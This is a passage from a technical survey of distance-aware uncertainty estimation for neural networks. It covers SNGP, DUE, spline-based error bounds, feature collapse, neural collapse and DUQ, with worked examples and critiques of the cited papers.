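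They write the solution as a mixture of the learned prediction and the uniform one, weighted by the probabilities that the input lies inside and outside the domain. But they also assume that the two regions do not overlap, so the weights are always zero or one for anyone who knows the boundary. Intermediate weights make sense only as uncertainty about where the boundary lies.

Real training sets are finite, so a model can have too little data about a sparse region inside its own domain. The second premise leaves this out. The argument takes the model's prediction there as given and allows for epistemic uncertainty only outside the domain.

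The adversarial premise is the most contestable, and Liu and colleagues concede in a footnote to the 2022 paper that the uniform prediction is conservative. It assumes that the true label is the most damaging one and that all the classes are semantically distinct. One of their examples is a pickup truck from CIFAR-100 shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has a truck class. If "truck" counts as the right label, a 91% prediction of truck has a Brier loss of 0.009, while the uniform prediction has a loss of 0.9. Liu and colleagues accept that a non-uniform prediction is sensible in such cases but exclude them from their analysis.

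Inputs that have none of the known labels are also a problem for the argument. If a digit classifier is shown a shoe, there are no true label probabilities for a scoring rule to compare its prediction with. Uniform probabilities also may not be the best response to a shoe if the system can decline to answer. The argument fits best when an unfamiliar input does have one of the known labels but the training data don't indicate which one.

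Liu and colleagues call distance awareness a necessary condition, but their premises, even if all granted, show only that the optimal strategy requires knowing whether an input is inside the domain. A detector that outputs 0 inside the domain and 1 outside, with no gradual rise in between, would be enough, and so would a well-placed threshold on feature density. The step from domain membership to distance is informal. It is plausible as engineering, because a model without the exact boundary has to estimate membership from something, and distance is an obvious candidate.

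The open choice of metric weakens the definition further. For example, the distance between two distinct inputs could be the difference in their softmax entropies plus a tiny constant. This is a valid metric, and under it an ordinary classifier that is confident on all its training images is almost perfectly distance aware. Such metrics therefore can't count as "suitable", but there is no generally accepted suitable metric for images. For sentences, Liu and colleagues suggest similarity of meaning.

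### Splitting the requirement in two

A network's class scores are g(h(x)), where h is the feature extractor and g is the output layer. (This h is the f of the earlier sections.) Liu and colleagues split distance awareness into a condition on each part. The output layer g must have uncertainty that reflects distance in feature space, and h must preserve distances, in the sense that

L₁ d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ d(x, x′)

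for some positive constants L₁ and L₂. This is the bi-Lipschitz condition.

An ordinary output layer fails the first condition because its confidence grows with distance from the class boundary, as in the worked example for DDU.

The two conditions together do not give strict distance awareness, because bounded stretching can change the order of distances. With L₁ = 0.5 and L₂ = 2, an input at distance 1 from a training point can end up 2 away in feature space, while one at distance 3 ends up 1.5 away. The bounds guarantee the order of two distances only if one is more than L₂/L₁ times the other.

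Experiments on toy data suggest that both conditions are needed. The 2020 paper tested a 12-layer network with a Gaussian-process output. With no constraint on its features, the network's uncertainty still depended strongly on distance from the class boundary. With spectral normalisation added, its uncertainty looked much like that of a Gaussian process applied directly to the two input coordinates. In the 2022 paper, a network with spectral normalisation but an ordinary output layer stayed confident far from the Two Moons data.

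### A Gaussian process on the features

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The function's values at any finite set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution, and a kernel gives the covariance between each pair of values. SNGP uses the radial basis function (RBF) kernel on features:

k(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2)

Nearby points have a kernel value close to one, so learning the function's value at one of them says a lot about the other. Distant points have a kernel value close to zero. Before training, the function has mean 0 and variance 1 everywhere. After observing values y at N training points, with noise of variance 1, its mean and variance at a new point are

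mean = k*ᵀ(K + I)⁻¹ y

variance = 1 − k*ᵀ(K + I)⁻¹ k*

where K contains the kernel values between training points and k* those between the new point and each training point. Far from all the data, k* is almost zero, so the mean returns to 0 and the variance to 1.

As an example, take a single feature with nine training points at −3 and nine at 3. The first nine have a target score of −4 and the others a target of 4. The kernel value between the two groups is about 10⁻⁸, so they hardly affect each other. Nine noisy observations at one place reduce the variance there from 1 to 1/(9 + 1) = 0.1, and in general

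variance ≈ 1 − 0.9 [exp(−(x − 3)²) + exp(−(x + 3)²)]

| Position | Distance to nearest training point | Average distance to training points | Mean score | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3.60 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 2.18 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

A linear output layer with the same mean scores, 0 at position 0 and 3.6 at position 3, would give a score of 7.2 at position 6.

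The table also shows a fault in the definition of distance awareness. Position 0 lies in the gap between the groups, yet its average distance to the training points is the same as that of position 3, which is on top of the data. Under the 2022 definition, a distance-aware model would have to be equally uncertain at both. The 2020 definition is worse because it uses the average squared distance, which is 9 in the gap and 18 at the data, so the model would have to be more uncertain at the data. The RBF Gaussian process does not satisfy the definition taken literally, although Liu and colleagues give it as a classic model that does. They seem to intend something closer to the distance to the nearest training data.

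The variance in the example is back to 98% of its prior value only two units from the data, so the scale of the features matters. If features varied with unit variance in 640 independent directions, two images of the same class would typically be about 36 units apart, and their kernel value would be around 10⁻²⁷⁸. Every new image would then look completely unfamiliar. Either training has to produce features whose distances suit the kernel's length scale, or the length scale has to be adjustable.

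### Random features and the Laplace approximation

The exact formulas require inverting an N × N matrix, which takes time proportional to N³. SNGP avoids this with random Fourier features, a fixed random layer of D cosines:

φ(h) = √(2/D) cos(−Wh + b)

The entries of W come from a standard Gaussian and those of b are uniform between 0 and 2π, and training never changes them. The layer is designed so that the inner product φ(h)ᵀφ(h′) approximates the RBF kernel. Each product of two cosines in it equals half the cosine of the difference of their arguments plus half the cosine of the sum. The cosine of the sum averages to zero because b is uniform, and the cosine of the difference averages to exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2) because the entries of W are Gaussian.

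The class score is then φ(h)ᵀβ, a linear model with D weights β that start from a standard Gaussian prior. For squared loss, its variance is

φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ + I)⁻¹φ(x)

where Φ has one row of random features per training point. A standard matrix identity turns this into the kernel formula above, with the approximate kernel in place of the exact one. The matrix to invert is now only D × D. Liu and colleagues used D = 1,024, so for 50,000 training images the inversion takes roughly 100,000 times less work.

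Classification uses cross-entropy instead of squared loss, and then the posterior distribution of β has no exact formula. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, and takes the covariance from the curvature of the loss at that point. For class k, the inverse covariance is

Σ_k⁻¹ = I + Σ_i p_ik (1 − p_ik) φ_i φ_iᵀ

where p_ik is the predicted probability of class k for training image i. Training proceeds as usual, by gradient descent on the cross-entropy plus a penalty ½‖β‖². During the last epoch (pass through the training data), the program also adds up the terms of this sum. Strictly, the features should stay fixed during that epoch, but Liu and colleagues found that this made no significant difference. For a new input, the variance of class k's score is φ(x)ᵀΣ_kφ(x), which needs no further passes through the network. On CIFAR-10, SNGP took 6.25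 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.91 for the plain network and 38.1 for an ensemble of ten.

Because of the factor p(1 − p), each training image that the network classifies confidently barely reduces the variance. Suppose 5,000 training images have identical features. If the network gives each of them a probability of 99.9%, their factors add up to about 5, and the variance at that point falls from 1 to 0.17. At 99.99%, they add up to only 0.5, and the variance falls only to 0.67. So when a network becomes very confident on its training data, its variance differs less between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, although it is still lower for familiar ones.

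### From variance to class probabilities

To get class probabilities, SNGP has to average the softmax over the Gaussian distribution of the scores. This integral has no exact formula. One can draw random scores and average their softmax values, which is fairly cheap because it repeats only the last step. The 2022 paper instead uses a mean-field approximation:

p(y | x) = softmax( mean(x) / √(1 + λ variance(x)) ), with λ = π/8

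The constant comes from the two-class case. Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, note that the average has an exact formula if the cumulative normal distribution Φ_N replaces the logistic sigmoid. For a score with mean μ and variance s², the average of Φ_N is Φ_N(μ/√(1 + s²)). The sigmoid of y is close to Φ_N(y√(π/8)), which has the same slope at zero, and substituting it multiplies the variance by π/8.

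In the example, treated as a two-class problem, the probability of the class at 3 is 97% at position 3, 87% at position 4, 60% at position 5 and 51% at position 6. Most of this decline comes from the mean falling back toward zero, because a variance of 1 divides the score by only 1.18. With a mean score of 7.2, like that of the linear layer at position 6, the probability would still be 99.8% despite the variance. A larger prior variance lowers the confidence further. Liu and colleagues tune it on held-out familiar data, but found that its value made little difference to OOD detection, probably because it does not change how inputs rank.

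Mucsányi and colleagues propose replacing the softmax with a sigmoid or Φ_N applied to each class score separately. They average each output with the formulas above, then rescale the averages to add up to one. On synthetic data, this was closer to the true average than earlier closed-form approximations, including the mean-field one. In tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with SNGP and two other methods, they report better uncertainty estimates than from sampling the softmax. A drawback is that the network has to be trained with the new output function.

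Like Yoon and Kim's method, SNGP assigns evenly spread class probabilities to both unfamiliar and ambiguous inputs, but its variance is still available as a separate score of epistemic uncertainty.

### Inducing points instead of random features

As the dataset grows, the random-feature approximation can wrongly reduce the variance even at inputs far from the training data. The exact Gaussian process behaves like a linear model with infinitely many weights, but SNGP's approximation has only D weights. Suppose the training data contain n copies each of D points whose random-feature vectors are linearly independent. Then ΦᵀΦ grows in proportion to n in every direction, so the variance falls roughly as 1/n at every input, however far it is from the data.

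Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) showed this effect in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* by fitting one-dimensional data with no points between −3 and 3. With a thousand training points, SNGP's uncertainty in the gap was large. With a million from the same distribution, they could not distinguish the uncertainty in the gap from the uncertainty where there were data. It is less clear how much this matters for an image classifier, because class features cluster tightly and may leave many of the D directions almost empty.

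Their own method, Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation (DUE), approximates the Gaussian process with inducing points. These are m artificial points Z in feature space that stand in for the N training points. Training learns their positions, along with a mean and a covariance matrix S for the function's values there, by maximising a lower bound on the probability of the training data. The variance at a new input is

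k(x, x) − k_Zᵀ K_Z⁻¹ (K_Z − S) K_Z⁻¹ k_Z

where K_Z contains the kernel values between inducing points and k_Z those between the input and each inducing point. Far from every inducing point, k_Z is close to zero and the variance returns to its prior value, regardless of the number of training points. In the experiment with the gap, DUE's uncertainty there was similar for a thousand points and a million.

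DUE clusters the features of a random training subset and starts the inducing points at the cluster centres. It sets the initial length scale to the average distance between those features, which solves the scale problem. Van Amersfoort and colleagues needed only ten inducing points on CIFAR-10, and adding more did not improve accuracy. An epoch took 107 seconds instead of 103. With ten points for ten classes, DUE's variance probably depends mainly on the distance to the nearest class centre, which would make it closely related to the Mahalanobis distance. Unlike a density with one Gaussian per class, DUE also works for regression, where there are no classes.

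One test of DUE used a benchmark in which the model predicts the effect of a treatment on individual patients and can refer some cases to an expert. When DUE referred a random 10% of cases, its root-mean-square error on the rest was 0.91. When it referred the 10% with the highest variance, the error was 0.48. For an ensemble of five networks, the same change reduced the error from 1.14 to 0.76.

Liu and colleagues repeated the one-dimensional comparison in 2022 and got a less favourable result for inducing points. Away from the data, the predictions depended on where the inducing points were and did not return to a mean of zero. Predictions from random features did return to zero, apart from some periodic ripples, though Liu and colleagues do not claim that random features are better. Part of the disagreement may be due to details, because DUE learns a constant mean for its Gaussian process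 and its predictions therefore need not return to zero. But the variance formula does show that an inducing point in an empty region can lower the variance there, and that familiar inputs far from every inducing point will look unfamiliar.

### Error bounds that rise with distance

SNGP and DUE have uncertainty scores that tend to rise with distance, but neither score limits how wrong a prediction can be. Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, ask for such a limit. Their u(x) has to be at least as large as the error |f(x) − f̂(x)| for every true function f allowed by the assumptions, where f̂ is the network. They also replace the average distance with the distance to the nearest training point τ*, which removes the problem with gaps. For differentiable functions, the requirement is

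∇u(x)ᵀ ∇d(x, τ*) ≥ 0 for all x

so u must never fall as x moves directly away from its nearest training point.

A simple bound meets both demands. If neither f nor f̂ can change faster than a known rate L, and the network reproduces the observed value at τ* exactly, then

|f(x) − f̂(x)| ≤ 2L ‖x − τ*‖ + ε

where ε is the largest possible noise in an observation. Both functions can move away from their values at τ* by at most L times the distance, and in the worst case they move in opposite directions. With L = 2 and ε = 0.1, the error is at most 2.1 at distance 0.5 and at most 12.1 at distance 3. Unlike a Gaussian-process variance, the bound doesn't level off. It holds for any network under these assumptions, but for an image classifier L is unknown, and the bound would probably be far too loose to be useful.

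Ataei and colleagues get tighter bounds from splines, which are curves made of polynomial pieces that join at points called knots. They place the knots at training inputs. Between knots, the error of an interpolating polynomial of degree k is at most

L_{k+1} / (k + 1)! · |Π_i (x − τ_i)|

where the product runs over the k + 1 nearest knots and L_{k+1} limits how fast the k-th derivative of the true function can change. This is zero at every knot and positive in between. Their earlier method, DAREK, applies it to networks made entirely of splines. The 2025 method, K-DAREK, passes each input coordinate through a small network with spectral normalisation, adds up the results and feeds them into a layer of splines. Its total bound is the spline layer's error plus the earlier layers' error multiplied by the rate at which the spline layer can amplify it.

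These bounds are only as reliable as the assumed rates of change. In the 2025 experiments, the true value fell outside DAREK's supposed worst-case bound up to 8.2% of the time. K-DAREK had no violations on the same tests, but Ataei and colleagues do not prove that its bound always rises with distance. They say they aim for distance awareness as measured on samples, by the share of test points where the gradient condition holds.

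A follow-up paper, *Draining Fictitious Knots* (Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman, 2026), proves that DAREK's bound violates the condition whenever the input has more than one dimension. DAREK treats each coordinate separately, so its interpolation error is zero wherever every coordinate matches that of some knot, even if the coordinates come from different knots. With knots at (−1, 0) and (1, 2), the bound is also zero at (−1, 2) and (1, 0), each of which is two units from the nearest real knot. With m knots in n dimensions, there are mⁿ such points, of which only m are real knots.

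Ataei and colleagues repair the bound by taking the larger of the old bound and a ramp proportional to the distance from the nearest real knot. In a small box around each real knot, they keep the old bound. Their proof, which covers only the first layer of a spline network, shows that the new bound satisfies the gradient condition if the box is small enough and the ramp steep enough. In a two-dimensional test of a one-layer network, the share of points that met the condition rose from 84.3% to 99.5%. They state that their settings satisfied the theorem's assumptions, but that should have given 100%, so the assumptions may not have held everywhere. The ramp satisfies the gradient condition only because it is a multiple of the distance, and it is not itself an error bound.

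Even in one dimension, the spline bound meets the condition only if the distance is chosen to suit it. With knots at 0, 1 and 2, the product |x(x − 1)(x − 2)| peaks between the first two knots at x ≈ 0.42. From there to x = 0.5, the bound falls slightly while the ordinary distance to the nearest knot is still increasing. The 2026 paper's definition allows other distances, which again makes the condition easier to satisfy.

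The exact Gaussian process does not always meet the stricter condition either. With one training point at 0 and nine at 1, and the same kernel and noise as before, the variance is 0.40 at position 0 and 0.24 at position 0.4, although 0.4 is further from its nearest training point. This is reasonable, because position 0.4 is closer to the nine observations, so the data determine the function more precisely there. In the tests by Ataei and colleagues, a Gaussian process met the condition at 99.55% of points on a task with 100 input dimensions, slightly less than the repaired one-layer spline network. A higher score on this measure therefore doesn't always mean a better estimate of uncertainty, because the distance to the nearest training point doesn't reflect how much other data is nearby.

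## What feature collapse is and why training causes it

The scores of DDU, SNGP and DUE all depend on an input's features, so feature collapse can affect all three. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term.

### Strict and approximate collapse

Collapse is strict if the extractor f maps an OOD input x and a familiar input x′ to the same feature vector, so that f(x) = f(x′). Any score s computed only from the features is then equal for both inputs, s(f(x)) = s(f(x′)), even if s is the exact density of the training features. A better density model, or more data to fit it, therefore cannot distinguish the two inputs. Distinguishing them requires a different extractor or a score that uses something other than these features.

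Strict collapse also limits the AUROC. Suppose that a share a of the OOD inputs have features with the same distribution as those of familiar inputs. Comparing one of these with a familiar input is a coin flip, so no score can exceed

AUROC = 1 − a/2

If a fifth of the OOD inputs collapse in this way, the best possible AUROC is 90%.

Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, define feature collapse more broadly, as distinct inputs having identical features. By that definition, every network with fewer features than input values has some collapse, because a continuous map into fewer dimensions always sends some distinct points to the same place. For example, a Wide-ResNet-28-10 turns the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image into 640 features. Much of this collapse is harmless. Two photographs of the same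 dog could have identical features without harming OOD detection. Collapse is harmful when an unfamiliar input has the same features as a familiar one.

Collapse is approximate if the OOD input's features differ from those of every familiar input but lie within the spread of the training features. The choice of density model then matters, because the features can still distinguish the OOD input from familiar ones. For example, if the features of one class form two tight groups and the OOD inputs fall between them, a single Gaussian assigns the OOD inputs a high density, while a kernel density estimate with narrow kernels assigns them a low one.

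### Why a classifier can lose the information

van Amersfoort and colleagues explain the cause with a classification problem that has only two input values, x₁ and x₂. Both follow a standard Gaussian. The label is the sign of x₁, except that noise occasionally flips it. The best possible classifier predicts the sign of x₁ and ignores x₂.

The input (1, 1000) is clearly OOD, because its second value is a thousand standard deviations from the mean. But an extractor that keeps only x₁ gives it the feature 1, the same as the ordinary input (1, 0).

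A small change to the example turns strict collapse into approximate collapse. The network now has a single feature z = x₁ + w·x₂ and predicts its sign. Over the training data, z has a standard deviation of about 1.

| Weight w | Feature of (1, 1000) | Extra classification errors (at most) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | strict collapse |
| 0.001 | 2 | 0.03% | approximate collapse |
| 0.01 | 11 | 0.3% | easy to detect |

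van Amersfoort and colleagues see a tension between sensitivity and accuracy, because a sensitive network has to represent changes that may be irrelevant to the label. For an input as extreme as (1, 1000), the cost is tiny. It is larger for OOD inputs closer to the data. To move (1, 10) to z = 4, w would have to be 0.3, and the classifier would make up to 9% more errors.

A network with room for two features can keep x₁ and x₂ separately and give x₂ a weight of zero in the output layer, so keeping x₂ does not increase the classification loss. The loss therefore allows collapse but does not require it. Whether x₂ survives depends on factors such as the number of features, the random starting weights and weight decay (a penalty on large weights, which shrinks any weight that does not help to reduce the loss). In a finite training set, x₂ will also correlate slightly with the labels by chance,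 so its weight in a real network is probably small but not zero. Approximate collapse is therefore probably more common than strict collapse.

### Should the input count as unfamiliar?

Whether a network should flag (1, 1000) depends on what x₂ measures. Van Amersfoort and colleagues argue that if x₁ and x₂ are medical measurements, a highly abnormal x₂ is notable and we would like to detect it. If x₂ is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet, the model is right to ignore it, however abnormal the value.

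The training data could be the same in both cases. They show that x₂ has no effect on the label within a few standard deviations of its mean, but not whether this is still true at 1000. We know from other sources that it is true for the planet's temperature, but we don't know this for the medical measurement, where an extreme value might mean that the usual relationship between x₁ and the label no longer holds. No training method can distinguish the two cases using these data alone, so a constraint that keeps x₂ in the features assumes that x₂ might matter.

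Designers can instead build known invariances into the network. Van Amersfoort and colleagues, for example, use convolutional layers because moving an object within an image should not change its class.

Feature collapse is related to excessive invariance, a term Jacobsen and colleagues used in 2019 for classifiers whose output stays the same when an input changes in a way that alters its correct label. Such a classifier must be wrong about at least one of the two inputs, whereas a network that ignores the planet's temperature makes no mistake. Excessive invariance also differs in being a property of the output, which can be unaffected by information that the features still contain. Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated it with invertible networks, whose full internal representation is different for every input, so it can occur without strict feature collapse.

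### Training that favours collapse

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove a more general version of the idea behind the two-feature example. They consider networks trained on a single kind of image, such as X-rays, and divide the information in each image into two independent parts. The class features x_y determine the label in the training set, and the domain features x_d show that the image is an X-ray. Let z be a representation that keeps everything relevant to the label y and minimises

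I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

where I is mutual information and β sets the balance between compressing the image and predicting its label. Then I(x_d; z) = 0. Information about x_d would increase the first term without making the label any easier to predict, so the best representation contains none.

Yang and colleagues call this outcome inevitable, which is too strong. Ordinary training minimises a classification loss without the term I(x; z), and they concede that full compression may not happen in practice. I(x; z) is also an average over the training distribution, so it does not determine how the extractor maps unfamiliar inputs. In the two-feature example, the extractor x₁ + max(0, x₂ − 10) contains practically no information about x₂ on the training data, where x₂ almost never exceeds 10, but it maps (1, 1000) to a feature of 991.

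Their measurements suggest that training on a single domain discards much of the domain information, but not all of it. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar medical images, detectors also accepted 53% of MNIST digits. They would have accepted 95% of the digits if the digits had the same features as medical images. On a benchmark of several single-domain datasets, a network pre-trained on ImageNet and then trained on a single domain accepted 38.9% of images from other domains. A network with only the pre-training accepted 0.9%, which supports the claim that single-domain training causes the loss.

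Some training objectives actively favour collapse. Deep kernel learning trains a feature extractor together with a Gaussian process on its features. In their paper on DUE, which belongs to this family, van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that the objective includes the penalty

log det(K + σ²I)

where K contains the kernel values between training points and σ² is the noise variance. Take two training points and σ² = 0.1. If their features are far apart, their kernel value is close to 0 and the penalty is log 1.21 ≈ 0.19. If their features are identical, the kernel value is 1 and the penalty is log 0.21 ≈ −1.56. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by moving features closer together, as long as the model still fits the labels.

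They describe the objective as pushing far-away points onto the features of the training set. This effect on OOD inputs must be indirect, because the objective is computed only from training points. A network that flattens some directions to bring training points together will often flatten them for other inputs too.

### Collapse in trained networks

Van Amersfoort and colleagues showed this most clearly with two-dimensional data containing two classes, each a Gaussian blob. They passed a grid of other points through each trained network and plotted the features. An unconstrained network squeezed the plane onto a single line, and a marked point from an empty part of the plane landed on top of the features of a class. A network with residual connections and spectral normalisation kept the relative distances between points, and the marked point stayed apart from the class features.

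Experiments on Two Moons gave similar results. Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary six-layer residual network and found that its last hidden layer mapped OOD points close to training points. Their plot is weak evidence by itself because it uses t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions without preserving distances. But the network also remained confident away from the data when they gave it a Gaussian-process output layer, as expected if its features had collapsed. Mukhoti and colleagues fitted a density to the features of a four-layer network without residual connections, and the density did not capture the uncertainty properly either.

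On real images, van Amersfoort and colleagues tested two earlier deep kernel learning methods with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data. With an unconstrained VGG-19 as the extractor, one method had an AUROC of 49.8%, no better than chance, and the other had 87.6%. Both still classified almost 94% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so high accuracy doesn't rule out feature collapse. With a spectrally normalised Wide-ResNet, both methods reached an AUROC of about 96%, though this changed the architecture as well as adding the constraint.

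In the Dirty-MNIST test by Mukhoti and colleagues, with Fashion-MNIST as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC of feature density varied much more between the three networks than that of softmax entropy. LeNet is a small early convolutional network, VGG-16 is a deeper one without residual connections, and the ResNet-18 had residual connections and spectral normalisation. The last column gives the largest share of clothing images whose features could have the same distribution as those of digits, calculated by applying the limit above to the density's AUROC.

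| Network | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, feature density | Largest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 84.2% | 71.4% | 57% |
| VGG-16 | 84.0% | 89.0% | 22% |
| ResNet-18, spectrally normalised | 83.0% | 99.9% | 0.2% |

Fitting a density to an arbitrary classifier's features can give worse uncertainty estimates than softmax entropy, as it did for LeNet.

### What overlapping densities can prove

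Mukhoti and colleagues plotted histograms of the log-density for digits and clothing. The histograms overlapped for LeNet and VGG-16, which they attribute to feature collapse. They saw no overlap for the ResNet-18 and concluded that there was no collapse. The lack of overlap does rule out identical features, because a clothing image with the same features as a digit would also have the same density, and the histograms would overlap.

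This rules out strict collapse only for the images tested. The same network could still map other kinds of OOD input onto the features of digits. The histograms must also overlap slightly, because the AUROC was 99.91% rather than 100%. In about nine of every 10,000 pairs of a digit and a clothing image, the clothing image had the higher density, so a few of the clothing images may have collapsed.

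Overlapping densities do not imply feature collapse, because very different feature vectors can have equal densities. The results for LeNet and VGG-16 are therefore compatible with strict collapse, approximate collapse, or quite distinct features that class-wise Gaussians describe badly.

A more direct test would measure the distance from each input's features to the nearest training features, and compare OOD inputs with familiar inputs held out of training. If the OOD distances were typically as small, the features would have collapsed, at least approximately. If they were much larger but the densities still overlapped, the overlap would come from the density model.

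### Neural collapse

Neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020, is a different phenomenon. It develops late in training, when the network already classifies almost all its training data correctly but the loss is still falling. It has four properties:

1. The training features of each class converge to the class mean.
2. Measured from the overall mean, the class means have equal lengths and equal angles between them, and lie as far apart as possible.
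3. The output layer's weight vectors line up with the class means.
4. The classifier chooses the class with the nearest mean.

With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means is −1/(C − 1). For three classes the means form an equilateral triangle, and for ten classes the angles are about 96°.

Neural collapse brings together the features of training inputs from the same class, while the harmful kind of feature collapse brings together the features of an unfamiliar input and a familiar one. Either can occur without the other. For example, if every training feature lies exactly on its class mean but the features of OOD inputs lie elsewhere, neural collapse is complete and OOD detection is easy.

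Feature collapse can also occur without neural collapse, as the two-feature example shows. Jimenez and Katzfuss measure neural collapse by the ratio of the variance within classes to the total variance, and treat a layer as collapsed if the ratio is below 0.2. They use this as a proxy for feature collapse when choosing a layer. For the extractor that keeps only x₁, the total variance is 1 and the variance within each class is 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36. Label noise would increase the variance within classes further. The ratio is above 0.2, so this measure does not classify the extractor as collapsed, even though it gives (1, 1000) and (1, 0) the same feature.

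*Heads collapse, features stay*, a 2025 paper on networks that learn a series of tasks, concludes that under neural collapse with weight decay, the features of OOD classes converge to the origin. This would be feature collapse in the broad sense, since many distinct inputs get the same features, but it would be harmless because the origin is far from every class mean. However, the result depends on an unusual definition of OOD. Under neural collapse, a class counts as OOD only if the network's average output for it is uniform. This excludes the inputs that matter most, such as a group of shoes that a digit classifier confidently labels as sevens.

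### When neural collapse helps OOD detection

Tighter classes make OOD inputs easier to detect only if training compresses familiar features more than unfamiliar ones. Suppose a class has a standard deviation of 1 in some direction and an OOD input lies 6 units from the class mean in that direction, which is a Mahalanobis distance of 6. Training then reduces the standard deviation to 0.1. If the OOD input moves to 3 units from the mean, its Mahalanobis distance rises to 30. If it moves to 0.2 units, the distance falls to 2 and the input looks familiar. If the input's distance from the mean shrinks by the same factor as the standard deviation, the Mahalanobis distance stays at 6.

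Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared the layers of a VGG-17 trained on a hundred ImageNet classes, using four OOD datasets. Layers with stronger neural collapse were better for OOD detection (correlation 0.77) but worse for learning new classes (correlation −0.60). They attribute the better detection to compact classes leaving less room for overlap with OOD features. But later layers usually have stronger neural collapse and also differ from earlier ones in other ways, so the correlation does not prove that collapse causes the improvement. The study also used the energy score, which is computed from the network's class scores, so the result may not carry over to feature density.

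*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls features towards their class centre, made OOD detection worse. The same paper reports good results from dividing features by their length, even though this also causes neural collapse early in training. The amount of collapse therefore can't fully explain these results, and how training produces it probably matters too.

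Later papers disagree about what Haas and colleagues found in their 2022 study of length normalisation and neural collapse. Harun and colleagues cite it as showing that normalisation induces neural collapse, which helps separate familiar inputs from OOD ones. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites it as showing that features close to neural collapse make this separation worse, and that normalisation partly corrects the problem.

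Whether a detector catches an OOD input also depends on the kind of input. Under complete neural collapse, the training features of ten classes vary in only nine directions. If the network compresses the remaining directions for all inputs, a detector that uses these features cannot distinguish an OOD input that differs from the training data only in those directions. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that this compression is why detectors fail on OOD inputs with simple geometric structure, which one would expect to be easy to detect.

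Other detectors make use of neural collapse. Collapse gives familiar inputs features of similar length, so *BootOOD* (2025) separates OOD inputs by feature length alone. It reports particularly good results on OOD inputs that resemble the training classes. This approach works only if OOD features differ in length from familiar ones, so it would fail for any input whose features land on a class mean.

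Neural collapse probably also makes DDU reject familiar inputs more often. As the training features of a class converge to a point, the Gaussian fitted to them becomes extremely narrow, while the features of new images of the same class usually scatter more widely.

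## The two-sided Lipschitz condition and the gradient penalty

The usual defence against feature collapse is the bi-Lipschitz condition. With Euclidean distances and positive constants L₁ and L₂, it reads

L₁ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs. For two images, ‖x − x′‖ is the square root of the summed squared differences between their pixels.

### Sensitivity and smoothness

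The lower bound, or sensitivity, rules out strict collapse, because two different inputs must have features at least L₁‖x − x′‖ apart. The upper bound, or smoothness, limits how far the features can move when the input changes slightly. Without it, a little camera noise could move the features of a familiar image far from the training features, and a detector would reject the image.

Smoothness alone does not prevent total feature collapse. A constant function f(x) = c maps every input to the same features, so the distance between any two outputs is zero and the upper bound holds for any L₂.

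The lower bound is also of little use if L₁ is tiny. In the two-feature example, the extractor (x₁, 0.001x₂) satisfies the condition with L₁ = 0.001 and L₂ = 1, but it puts the OOD input (1, 1000) only one unit from the ordinary input (1, 0). An RBF kernel with a length scale of 1 would treat the two as quite similar. A Mahalanobis distance would still flag the OOD input, because the second feature has a standard deviation of only 0.001 on the training data. So how small L₁ can safely be depends on the output layer.

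A large L₁ is no guarantee either, since multiplying all the features by 1,000 raises both constants without adding any information. This rescaling does not change the ratio L₂/L₁, which Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024) call the distortion in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*. They also point out that estimating a network's two constants is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient way to check the condition after training. Methods instead try to encourage it during training or build it into the architecture.

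### Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification

Van Amersfoort and colleagues encouraged it during training, in a method they called Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ). DUQ replaces the softmax layer with a distance to one centroid per class:

K_c(x) = exp( −‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²) )

The learned matrix W_c turns the features into n numbers, the centroid e_c is a vector of the same length, and σ is a length scale. The network predicts the class with the largest K_c, and that largest value is also its certainty. Dividing by n makes the exponent depend on the average squared deviation from the centroid. With σ = 0.1, their setting for images, the kernel value falls quickly:

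| Root-mean-square deviation from the centroid | Kernel value |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 |

Unlike softmax probabilities, kernel values don't have to add up to one, so they can all be close to zero. This happens when an input is far from every centroid, meaning that no class fits. Ambiguous inputs can also get low certainty, and van Amersfoort and colleagues concede that DUQ has no formal way to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart.

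The training loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

L = −Σ_c [ y_c log K_c + (1 − y_c) log(1 − K_c) ]

y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term pulls an image towards its own centroid, and the second pushes it away from the other centroids. If three classes have kernel values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 and the first is correct, each class contributes −log 0.9 and the loss is 0.32.

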